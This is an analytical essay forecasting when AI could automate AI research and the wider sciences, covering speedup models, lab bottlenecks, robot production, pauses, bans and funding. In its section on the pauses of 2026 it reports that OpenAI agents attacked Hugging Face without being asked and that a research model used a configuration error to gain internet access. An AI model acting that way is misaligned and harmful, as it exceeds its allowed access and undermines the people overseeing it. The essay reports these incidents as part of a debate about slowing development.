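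Extrapolating uplift per index point gives December 2027 if employees' reports of their own uplift are accurate, and July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation a year ago. The second date is earlier because the whole speedup would have happened in the past year, which implies faster growth.

In Davidson's model, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives within about a year, but only if software improvements can keep speeding up further improvements without more chips. This condition is an assumption of the model, so the model can't be evidence that it holds. Someone who thinks $r$ is below 1 rejects the assumption and can therefore reject the model's date without disputing its arithmetic.

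### Filtering the model's runs

For the November forecast, the forecasters reused the AI Futures Model rather than rebuilding it in full. The model's uncertain inputs include how much faster AI makes coding and how much research taste improves as effective compute grows. Each run uses one value for each input and simulates the following years. The forecasters kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) was February 2027.

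That is earlier than the research-taste method's date for two reasons. In the surviving runs, AI usually has better research taste in September 2026, matching a median human researcher in the typical run. These runs also include the speedup from further automation between then and the arrival of a SAR.

The dates move later if the runs must also show an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026. Most runs that reach 1.7 in November were apparently below 1.2 in May, so they are growing very fast. Runs that meet both requirements grow more slowly, so the November figure alone implies faster growth than the two figures together support.

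Filtering works well if the model is right and only its inputs are uncertain. But before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had reached an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November in fewer than 4% of its runs. When so few runs fit, the model may have the wrong structure, and then there is no particular reason to trust the runs that match in November about 2027.

A strict filter also treats METR's estimate as exact, so it raises the chance that the true figure is at least 1.7 from 4% to 100%. If METR's findings were five times as likely with a true figure of at least 1.7 as with a lower one, the chance would rise to only 17%. If they were 20 times as likely, it would rise to 45%. Someone who trusted the old model and doubted METR's measurement would therefore move their date much less than the filtered runs suggest.

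The forecasters called METR's report their most important single source, but they had other reasons to revise their dates, including the simple extrapolations and Anthropic's automation figures. They said they had published quickly because the subject was urgent, and that their modelling might contain errors. Nearly all of their methods use data about Anthropic, and several use its employees' answers or its own measurements. If those data exaggerate the acceleration, the dates based on them will all be too early.

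### Will the pace keep rising?

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiments or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, so other researchers can't examine the evidence that matters most for 2027.

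The pace of progress could double once whether progress then sustains itself or peters out. If AI agents suddenly became good enough to write most of a company's code, research would speed up once, whatever the value of $r$. Further acceleration would require the agents to take over more of the remaining work or to do it better. A July 2026 article by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, listed in METR's *Notes*, describes a model of whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. This can't be determined from METR's two headline numbers, which measure how much faster progress has become, not how much harder the next improvement will be.

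Computing power could become the limit even if $r$ is high. Anthropic's acceleration happened while the company was also adding chips, so we can infer little from it about how fast AI could improve with a fixed supply. If AI agents and experiments compete for the same chips, then as a company automates more of its research, each new agent may leave less computing power for the experiments it plans.

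In February 2026, Kwa reduced the AI Futures Model to eight parameters and used it to predict that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. That is several years later than the November forecasts for a SAR, though the milestones differ. Kwa made the prediction months before METR had evidence that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which would presumably make the predicted date earlier.

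Another year of measurements may not show whether the pace of progress is constant or rising. At a constant pace of 2, Anthropic would make two years of progress, measured at the historical rate, between October 2026 and October 2027. If its pace started at 2 and doubled over the year, it would make about 2.9 years of progress. METR's 95% interval for the past year ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so a measurement with similar uncertainty could barely distinguish these outcomes. But if four years of work at the historical rate remained in October 2026, it would be finished in October 2028 at the constant pace and in January 2028 if the pace kept doubling each year.

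## When would the other sciences follow AI research?

AI research happens mostly on computers, but a biologist also has to grow cells, breed mice and wait for the mice to age. A physicist may need a detector that takes years to build, and a drug company needs volunteers, hospitals and a regulator's permission. The Superhuman AI Researcher that the AI Futures Project expects in 2027 would not have to do any of this, so its arrival would not mean that PASTA had been achieved.

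Some of the remaining steps need human hands, while others only take time, such as waiting for a culture to grow. PASTA can't arrive until machines can do the important laboratory work. Waiting takes no labor, so it delays PASTA's discoveries but not its arrival.

Some delays come from institutions rather than natural processes. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) mention a meeting that the American drug regulator held on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason for the wait is that the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

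### What slow steps do to a project

Suppose AI makes a share $s$ of a project's time $k$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project then speeds up by

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

If AI can do seven years of a ten-year project 100 times as fast, but can't speed up the other three years of experiments, the seven years shrink to less than a month and the project takes 3.07 years. That is a speed-up of about 3.3, which matches the formula with $s = 0.7$ and $k = 100$.

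| Share of time that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Better AI soon stops speeding up research unless it also reduces the share of the work that is slow. Waiting for training runs limits AI companies in the same way, but the slow share is probably larger in many other sciences.

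The formula describes a single project. A field with abundant AI researchers could run a hundred projects at once and learn far more each year, even if every project still took three years. This works well for independent projects, such as tests of a hundred different alloys, but much less well when each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

### Jones's model of AI in research

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds a similar idea into an economic model. Research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them and machines can do some, where "machines" includes microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible. If $r(j)$ is the output on task $j$, the rate of progress is proportional to

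$$\left[\int_0^1 r(j)^{\theta}\,dj\right]^{1/\theta}$$

The number $\theta$ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. If $\theta$ is 1, this is an ordinary average, and very good work on one task can make up for poor work on another. If $\theta$ is −1, it is a harmonic mean, in which the lowest values count most. Suppose two equally important tasks both start with an output of 1. If the output of one rises to a million, the ordinary average rises to about 500,000, but the harmonic mean stays below 2.

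Jones thinks −1 is a reasonable value for much of science. An earlier study he co-wrote estimated $\theta$ for hundreds of fields and found it below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1. That study looked at differences between the people on a team, so applying its result to machines is an assumption. He also points out that a computer can run in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

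In this model, people do the tasks that AI can't, and those tasks limit the gains from more intelligence. A small improvement in machines speeds up research in proportion to the machines' share of research spending, which Jones puts at roughly a third, so machines that are 10% better make research about 3% faster. Even if machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would be only 2.25 times as fast.

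The simple formula gives 1.5 for the same case, since a third of the work now takes no time. Jones's figure is higher because the laboratory can also take the third of its budget that it used to spend on machines and spend it on the slow tasks. Those tasks then get 1.5 times as much money, and 1.5 times 1.5 is 2.25. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, and the telescopes and centrifuges don't improve, the limit falls to 1.44.

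Much larger gains require AI to take over tasks that people do now. With $\theta$ at −1 and machines that are infinitely good at everything they do, the limits are:

| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 80% | 56 |
| 90% | 225 |

The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. Jones expects very large gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps only modest gains in drug development and particle physics.

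His model may underestimate waits, because money can't shorten some of them. A company that doubles the budget of a drug trial may find patients sooner, but it can't shorten a five-year follow-up. The simple formula is probably the better guide to fields where such waits take up most of the time.

Jones argues that researchers could start measuring the important quantities now. Official statistics already give the share of spending that goes on machines. Benchmarks can show which tasks AI does more cheaply than people, if they divide real research into small enough steps. He cites PaperBench, which breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks. The best AI reported in his 2025 paper could do 21% of them. Experimenters could estimate $\theta$ by varying how well each task is done and measuring the effect on the final result.

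He also warns that most benchmarks report an ordinary average of correct answers, which makes AI look more useful than it is in any field where one bad step ruins the project.

### The case for a short lag

MacAskill and Moorhouse, who work with Forethought, argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They use the same kind of equation that economists apply to AI software, with values estimated for the whole economy. For technology to advance ten times as fast, research effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold and then, because ideas get harder to find, grow by 40% a year. After ten years, it would be $21.5 \times 1.4^{10}$, or roughly 620, times today's level.

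In their conservative scenario, AI's research effort grows fivefold a year for ten years after it matches that of all human researchers, a total increase of about ten-millionfold. To allow for laboratories and experiments, they raise their estimate of the increase needed to 10,000-fold, which is still about a thousand times smaller than the increase in the scenario.

But the allowance depends on how thinking and physical work combine. In the equation behind it, research effort is $C^{0.7}P^{0.3}$, where $C$ is thinking and $P$ is physical labour and equipment. If $P$ stays fixed and $C$ grows 10,000-fold, effort grows 631-fold. If effort is instead a harmonic mean of $C$ and $P$ with the same weights, it grows only 3.3-fold. The two sides disagree about how far thinking can replace experiments, so they could disagree about science even if they agreed on how much AI there will be.

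MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge the difficulty in a footnote, where they consider a model in which each added researcher helps less because progress has to wait for experiments that must happen in sequence. Their ten-millionfold increase then gives only slightly more than a tenfold speed-up, and they say the case "no longer seems clear", especially once they allow for ideas getting harder to find.

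They argue that thinking can replace a lot of physical work. AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments and analysing the results in detail. They could also search old data for things people missed, and use simulations in fields such as biochemistry and materials science.

An experiment can become more informative without becoming faster. At the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, researchers currently bake a mixture for, say, three hours and see only what went in and what came out. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, a new furnace system will track the reactions during baking and adapt the experiment as it runs. If improvements like this let one experiment replace five, the slow 30% in the earlier example would shrink to 6% of the original time, and the speed-up would rise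 from 3.3 to about 15.

Both sides use AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have taken 80 years to produce what AlphaFold produced in one. Jones replies, in effect, that finding a protein's shape is one step in designing a drug, and that drug design as a whole did not speed up much. These claims are compatible, but the second is more relevant to predicting when PASTA will arrive.

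They also disagree about how much the slow sciences would limit overall progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there could be a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields advanced enough. Jones expects the slow fields to hold back the whole economy, just as slow tasks hold back a project. A very long life, for example, requires cures for heart disease, cancer and dementia, not just one of them.

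### Who will do the laboratory work?

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* gives a reason to expect that other office-based research would be automated soon after AI research. A researcher's job depends on acting independently, working with many kinds of information and keeping track of a long project. AI that could do all of this could also do most other jobs. The argument is fairly convincing for theoretical chemistry or the analysis of clinical data, but weaker for work that needs manual skill.

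Laboratory work may be among the last manual work that machines take over. Carroll (2026), in *For automation the wet lab has an incredibly long tail*, predicts that laboratories will automate one procedure at a time, beginning with those they run in huge numbers. The work is varied, and few engineers would build a machine for a task that a laboratory does once, such as Carroll's bicycle trip to a supermarket for a fresh coconut in the first year of his PhD. He expects most laboratory tasks to wait until robots can do skilled manual work in general, such as plumbing and electrical repairs.

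If Carroll is right, the date of PASTA depends heavily on general-purpose robots. AI researchers could help invent them, but factories would still have to make them. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. With unlimited funding, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China, and usually two years or more in the West. The supply of precision gears for the joints would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year until suppliers expanded.

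They imagine that robots suddenly become so useful at the end of 2027 that demand is almost unlimited. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. These figures assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion, and they don't account for robots building more robots, so very capable AI might expand production faster.

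Science needs far fewer robots than the whole economy does. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the number of researchers in the world at roughly ten million, and many of them never use laboratory equipment. If two million robots were built each year and a tenth went to laboratories, laboratories would get 200,000 a year. Once robots are good enough to do laboratory work, a shortage of them might therefore delay automation by a few years, but probably not by decades. The time needed to make them good enough is much less certain.

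MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI scientists might also manage human workers, who would run more experiments until robots could take over. This would speed up science, but it would not yet be PASTA, because people would still be doing essential work.

### Is there an estimate in years?

There appears to be no published estimate of the time between automated AI research and PASTA. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a lag "of a few years" before more AI research effort speeds up technology, but they don't calculate it.

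The closest forecasts are two from early 2026, one by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and one by Cotra. Both estimate when AI will reach parity, the point at which losing the AIs would hurt more than losing the people. Greenblatt's physical milestone includes mining, manufacturing and warfare, as well as research in fields such as biotechnology and materials. Cotra's covers everything needed to make and run AI systems.

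| Forecaster | Median for parity in AI research | Median for physical parity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Early 2031 | Late 2034 | Almost 4 years |
| Cotra | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 | About 2.5 years |

The lag is probably shorter than these differences suggest. Greenblatt warns that subtracting one milestone's median date from another's usually overstates the median wait between the two, because each step has some chance of taking a very long time. Suppose the first milestone has a 60% chance of taking 2 years and a 40% chance of taking 20, and the second then has a 60% chance of taking 1 more year and a 40% chance of taking 10 more. The median time to reach the first milestone is 2 years and the median time to reach the second is 12. Those medians are 10 years apart, but the median wait between the milestones is only 1 year.

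Greenblatt's median forecast dates for AI research parity and TED-AI (AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks) are about 3.5 years apart. But if AI research parity arrives before 2035, his median wait between the two is about 1.75 years, or half that gap. If the same ratio held for his physical milestone, the wait would be about two years.

These milestones don't match PASTA closely. Parity is easier to reach than PASTA because people can still be doing important work at that point, but running mines and winning wars go well beyond science. Greenblatt says his picture of physical industry could change considerably, because there is little serious analysis of it.

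If AI research is automated earlier, the physical lag could be longer because the robot industry would have had less time to grow. There would be few useful robots in 2027, but there might be millions by 2037. Greenblatt expects other cognitive milestones, however, to follow faster if AI research reaches parity early.

Some people expect a much longer wait because earlier technologies were slow to raise productivity. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* compares AI to computers, which businesses bought for more than a decade before their productivity clearly improved. He cites a study in which about 90% of firms reported no measurable effect from AI over three years. The comparison is a good reason to expect delays while people reorganise their work around AI, but it is less useful for predicting what happens once AI can do that reorganising itself.

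In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree even more widely about a harder milestone, AI that could sustain itself and grow if every human died. Cotra thinks it is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never happen. They disagree partly about tacit knowledge, the skill that experienced workers have but have never written down. Laboratories also depend on tacit knowledge, and AI can't learn it just by reading papers.

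### What different fields showed in 2026

Mathematics doesn't have to wait for laboratory experiments, and AI has made dramatic progress in it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not made public (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). They include a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

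Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI said that results without such proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians still have to read those. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes checking AI-generated ideas as a new bottleneck for science in general. If finding a proof used to take 80% of the time and checking it 20%, making only the finding 100 times as fast would make the whole process 4.8 times as fast. Automatic checking removes that limit in mathematics, but a computer can't confirm a claim about a living cell in the same way.

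The evidence from biology is harder to interpret. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A research group in Copenhagen then said that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

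If the Copenhagen group is right, Claude's contribution came after years of human work. That would fit the idea that AI can get more out of existing data, but we would learn little from it about how quickly AI could have made the discovery without that data. Until someone establishes what Claude added, the case is weak evidence for either a short lag or a long one.

A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues tested whether AI could help novices do laboratory work. Of the novices who could use AI, 5.2% completed the full set of biological procedures, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI, and the small difference in favour of the internet means very little.

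The result still gives reason to doubt that AI could rely on directing unskilled workers until robots are ready, since few beginners became competent laboratory staff even with good instructions. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have repeated it with 2026 models. It also tested novices, while AI scientists would presumably hire trained technicians where they could.

Together, these cases suggest that mathematics is much closer to automation than laboratory biology is. They can't show how many years separate the two, because each case measures something different.

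### Does gradual automation have a date?

If AI takes over research one task at a time, science may not become automated on any particular day. Karnofsky expected many AI systems to take on increasingly broad work, and Carroll expects laboratories to change procedure by procedure.

A reader of Karnofsky's article on Cold Takes also objected that PASTA and transformative AI were too vague to score forecasts of them. The reader pointed out that the world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840, during the Industrial Revolution, which is the usual yardstick for transformative AI, but grew about 30-fold between 1940 and 2020. Computers played a large part in the later growth, so someone could argue that existing software already qualifies as transformative AI.

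This is a good objection to loose definitions, but a gradual process can still cross a precise threshold. Cotra's tests, which measure how much output would fall if people stopped working, can apply to any field. Suppose that removing all the people from materials science would stop progress in 2030, and that the loss then shrinks by 10 percentage points a year. It would fall below 25%, Cotra's threshold for full automation of AI research, in mid-2037. Nobody in the field would notice anything special that summer, but a forecaster could still be right or wrong about the date.

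The choice of threshold matters greatly when the last tasks are the hardest. PASTA requires automating "essentially all" of the human work, which could mean 95% or 99%. If laboratories have as many rare and awkward tasks as Carroll thinks, AI could reach 99% many years after it reaches 95%. Mathematics, chemistry and medicine would also cross any threshold at different times, so a single date for science needs a rule for combining the dates for each field.

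Forecasters could avoid some of this trouble by predicting when AI will speed up science. In Jones's model, research becomes about ten times as fast once AI takes over 80% of the tasks people do now, if machines also become roughly ten times as productive. People would still be doing the other 20%, so the speedup could happen well before PASTA is complete.

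## What could delay it or stop it from ever happening?

Karnofsky's argument that PASTA is "in a sense" inevitable has four steps:

1. Human brains do scientific research.
2. Brains are physical objects that exist in their billions and need no rare materials.
3. A machine that does what brains do in research should therefore be possible.
4. If society and computing keep advancing, somebody will eventually build one.

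The first three steps concern what is possible, but the fourth is a prediction about what people will do, and they might never build such a machine even if they could. Karnofsky gave the argument only a sentence or two, though in a footnote he refers readers to *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a spoof of common arguments that such AI can't exist.

Even if the argument is right, we can infer almost nothing from it about the date. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a mistake from 1903. People knew from birds that flight was possible, but the New York Times reasoned from the slow evolution of wings that a flying machine might take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about two months later.

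### How it could fail

The third step is wrong if research needs something from people that no machine can supply. Roger Penrose has argued that human understanding depends on physical processes no computer can carry out, and his main example is mathematical insight. AI has since written new proofs that a computer can check, including many of those OpenAI released in October 2026. Penrose could still be right about understanding, but the proofs suggest that a machine can produce new mathematics without it. And if the brain relies on such physical processes, engineers might build a machine that uses them too.

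Timothy B. Lee doubts that AI will ever manage without people, and his reasons are more practical, resting partly on tacit knowledge. But managing without people is a harder milestone to reach than PASTA, and tacit knowledge seems more likely to delay automation than to prevent it. Apprentices pick it up by watching and practising, and robots might do the same.

AI that could do research might still cost too much to use, depending on what people are willing to pay. HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than workers, so it would never arrive if they always cost more. PASTA's definition has no such condition, and a government might pay extra for a cure or a weapon. Suppose an AI could do a researcher's job at 1,000 times the cost. If computation per dollar grew 49% a year, the recent rate for AI chips, the AI would cost the same as the researcher after about 17 years, even if algorithms never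 improved. AI would stay too expensive only if chips and algorithms both stopped improving while it still cost much more than a researcher. Cotra's model allows for such limits, but only after the price of computation has fallen a millionfold.

If civilisation collapsed, the condition in the fourth step would no longer hold. Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast excludes this risk. A collapse would rule out automation only if the survivors never rebuilt an advanced economy. Otherwise it would cause a very long delay.

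The size of this risk depends on how long automation would take without it. If every year brings a chance $h$ of automation and a much rarer chance $c$ of permanent collapse, the one that comes first settles the matter, and the chance that automation ever happens is

$$p = \frac{h}{h+c}$$

If $c$ is 0.1% a year, $p$ is 95% when $h$ is 2% and 75% when $h$ is 0.3%. People who expect a long wait should therefore be less sure that automation will ever happen.

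The risk of collapse also makes the median date earlier, given that automation happens, because a collapse is more likely to prevent a late arrival than an early one. With $h$ at 0.3%, the median wait falls from 231 years without the risk to 173 years with it.

People could choose to prevent the automation of research through a lasting ban. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to act before smarter-than-human AI exists because they think it is possible and would be lethally dangerous. But a ban would have to hold in every country able to train such models, and it would have to become stricter over time. If algorithms kept tripling in efficiency each year, a legal limit on training computation would have to fall by two-thirds a year to have the same effect. A ban might slow research on algorithms, but it would also have to survive every change of government. With even a 2% chance of ending each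 year, it would last 50 years on average and would almost certainly end within three centuries, so most bans that people call permanent would probably only cause a long delay.

### What a pause and a ban do to the dates

A pause makes automation later without changing the chance that it ever happens. A permanent ban lowers that chance. For a simple case, take an invented forecast in which automated research is certain to arrive and is equally likely in each of the ten years from 2027 to 2036. Then add a 40% chance of a two-year pause and a 5% chance of a permanent ban, either of which would start at once and stop all progress. That leaves a 55% chance of no interference. If $G_0(t)$ is the original curve, the new unconditional curve is

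$$F(t) = 0.55\,G_0(t) + 0.40\,G_0(t-2)$$

The ban adds nothing, so $F$ levels off at 95%. Dividing by 0.95 gives the curve for the cases in which automation eventually happens:

| By the start of | Original forecast | Unconditional, with pause and ban | Given that it ever happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 20% | 11% | 12% |
| 2032 | 50% | 40% | 42% |
| 2034 | 70% | 59% | 62% |
| 2037 | 100% | 87% | 92% |
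| 2039 | 100% | 95% | 100% |

The median moves from the start of 2032 to February 2033 on the unconditional curve and to November 2032 on the conditional one. The possible pause accounts for about ten months of the 13-month unconditional delay, and the possible ban for the other three. Because this ban starts immediately, it lowers the probability of early and late dates in the same proportion and doesn't shift the conditional curve. A ban that began in 2033 would lower the probability of only later dates, so it would make the conditional median earlier, as the risk of collapse does.

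A real two-year pause could delay automation by much less than two years. If only the leading company or country stops, a rival a few months behind can take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models and use methods that American companies have already shown to work.

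China could therefore overtake the United States during a long American pause, but it would advance more slowly without a leader to follow. According to ChinaTalk, limiting American companies' computing power, or their use of AI in research, would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. If so, an American slowdown would also slow China and delay the first automated research anywhere by more than the present gap suggests.

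### The pauses of 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole AI industry to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to.

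Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, and that the United States seek coordination with China. He didn't propose halting training, but he thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

Companies' pauses have been far shorter. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days later in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had agents try to break out of their restricted environments during the pause, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after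 security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced this on 23 October.

Anthropic's delay is longer and affects an earlier stage of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but still wanted to slow down. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to make it behave more reliably as intended. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

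The delay may slow Anthropic's progress by less than six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that Amodei expected them to make up some of the lost time. But Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. If they stay there, Anthropic could develop new abilities more slowly well after January.

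Some observers doubt that Anthropic gave up anything. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that the company might just have finished pretraining some models and moved on to the next stage. That would fit the report that Anthropic completed three unreleased models between July and October. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. It adds that Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. Its author believes the company did postpone something, since false statements to investors carry legal risk.

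The best-known recent measurements and forecasts don't include the effect of this delay. METR's study of Anthropic ended on 29 October, before the month in which pretraining would have started, and the AI Futures Project assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown for its November dates. A six-week delay at the leading company can directly move the date by about six weeks at most, far less than the three years between Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for an Automated Coder. OpenAI's 11 days don't add to Anthropic's six weeks, because the date depends on whichever company finishes first.

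Anthropic is also testing a rule that could matter more in the long run. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at about 60 to 90 days and lets the authorities extend it.

If AI's contribution to the pace of research doubles every year, a wait that keeps a company's AI 14 days behind its best model would reduce that contribution by roughly 3%. A wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce it by roughly 11% to 16%. The effect would be much larger if AI could build its own successor within weeks, since the law would then allow only about four to six generations a year.

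### Will governments force a slowdown?

The American government refused to restrain development when the companies first asked. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump responded within two days of Amodei's September essay by saying that whoever wins with AI wins. Trump said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (CBS News, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that he saw AI as a contest with China and wanted as little regulation as possible. Congress was divided and inactive, and Garekar thought major legislation was unlikely before a serious incident.

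Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", an unusual position even compared with those of rival governments. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his attitude with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

By early December the administration was asking for more oversight, but it still wasn't asking companies to slow down. On 3 December it met six companies that had signed its voluntary accord on AI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. A company could meet these commitments without slowing its research.

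Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing. Amodei's proposed law would go much further than the accord. Mynavi News says it would let the authorities block a company from training or using a model that posed an unacceptable risk or fell short of safety standards. This could mean anything from a brief pause to a ban, depending on how long the block lasted.

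UA.News reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a different kind of limit, flexible caps on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become. If the caps were set well above human ability, AI could automate research without reaching them, so they might not delay PASTA much.

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that this seems to be a reason against America or Anthropic stopping alone. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. Amodei's other reasons (AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely) would still apply in that case. If leaders who think AI is dangerous still oppose a worldwide halt, a permanent ban is less likely, even if they support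 short pauses.

### Chips, electricity and money

Shortages can delay automated research even if no one decides to slow down. ETV Bharat reports that METR saw no clear sign that this would happen at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but longer forecasts depend on supplies growing for years.

Chips are the first constraint, because their total supply has grown more slowly than the largest training runs. Amazon and Alphabet are designing their own processors to depend less on Nvidia, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026).

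Those chips also need power. If chips did 40% more computation per watt every year, and the total computing power of chips sold kept growing 2.5-fold a year as it has recently, each year's new chips would still need 1.8 times as much electricity as the previous year's. Local politics can also be an obstacle. Scripps News reported in November that American voters had elected governors to curb data centres. Nvidia and SpaceX have presented a computing platform for data centres in orbit, which would avoid both the grid and local politics but would first have to be launched.

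A halt in spending growth could cause the longest delay, because most of the growth in training computation has come from higher spending. If spending on the largest training runs stopped rising, cheaper chips alone would increase computation by about 49% a year. In the earlier example, where automating research takes 2,000 times as much computation as Grok 4 used, the wait would grow from 4.7 years to 19. If algorithms also tripled in efficiency each year, the wait would grow from 2.8 years to 5.1. It may be longer still, since researchers need computing power to find better algorithms.

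Investors are still lending, but on worse terms to some companies. Világgazdaság reports that AI-related borrowing in 2026 has passed $500 billion. The largest cloud and data-centre companies account for $279 billion of that, more than two and a half times what they borrowed in all of 2025. Over three months, the premium for the risk of default rose by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and by 1.78 points for Oracle. On $10 billion of new debt, an increase like CoreWeave's would add $557 million a year in interest.

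AI developers also depend on outside money. OpenAI may spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, a shortfall about 80% larger than earlier forecasts, although its expected revenue has risen to $35 billion. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27% of that went to serving paying customers. The rest paid for things like training, research and free use.

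Those costs give companies a financial reason to slow down, in addition to safety concerns. Világgazdaság argues that a slower race could make Anthropic more profitable, because it could spend less on new models and earn more from its existing ones. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the training delay made headlines, though index funds were also due to buy the stock that day.

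## How have dated forecasts fared, and how should they be combined?

AI has not automated scientific research yet, so we can't tell which forecast of the date is closest. But some forecasters have been publishing dates long enough for us to see how often they revise them, and some of their predictions about smaller steps can now be checked.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving, in forecasts since 2018. By AGI they mean TED-AI, which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022. The group derived the 2070 figure from the 30% chance he gave for 2040. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, when his odds were roughly the same as Karnofsky's.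 He moved it to 2050 in 2022, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated AI's progress on two benchmarks. By April 2025 he had moved it to 2031.

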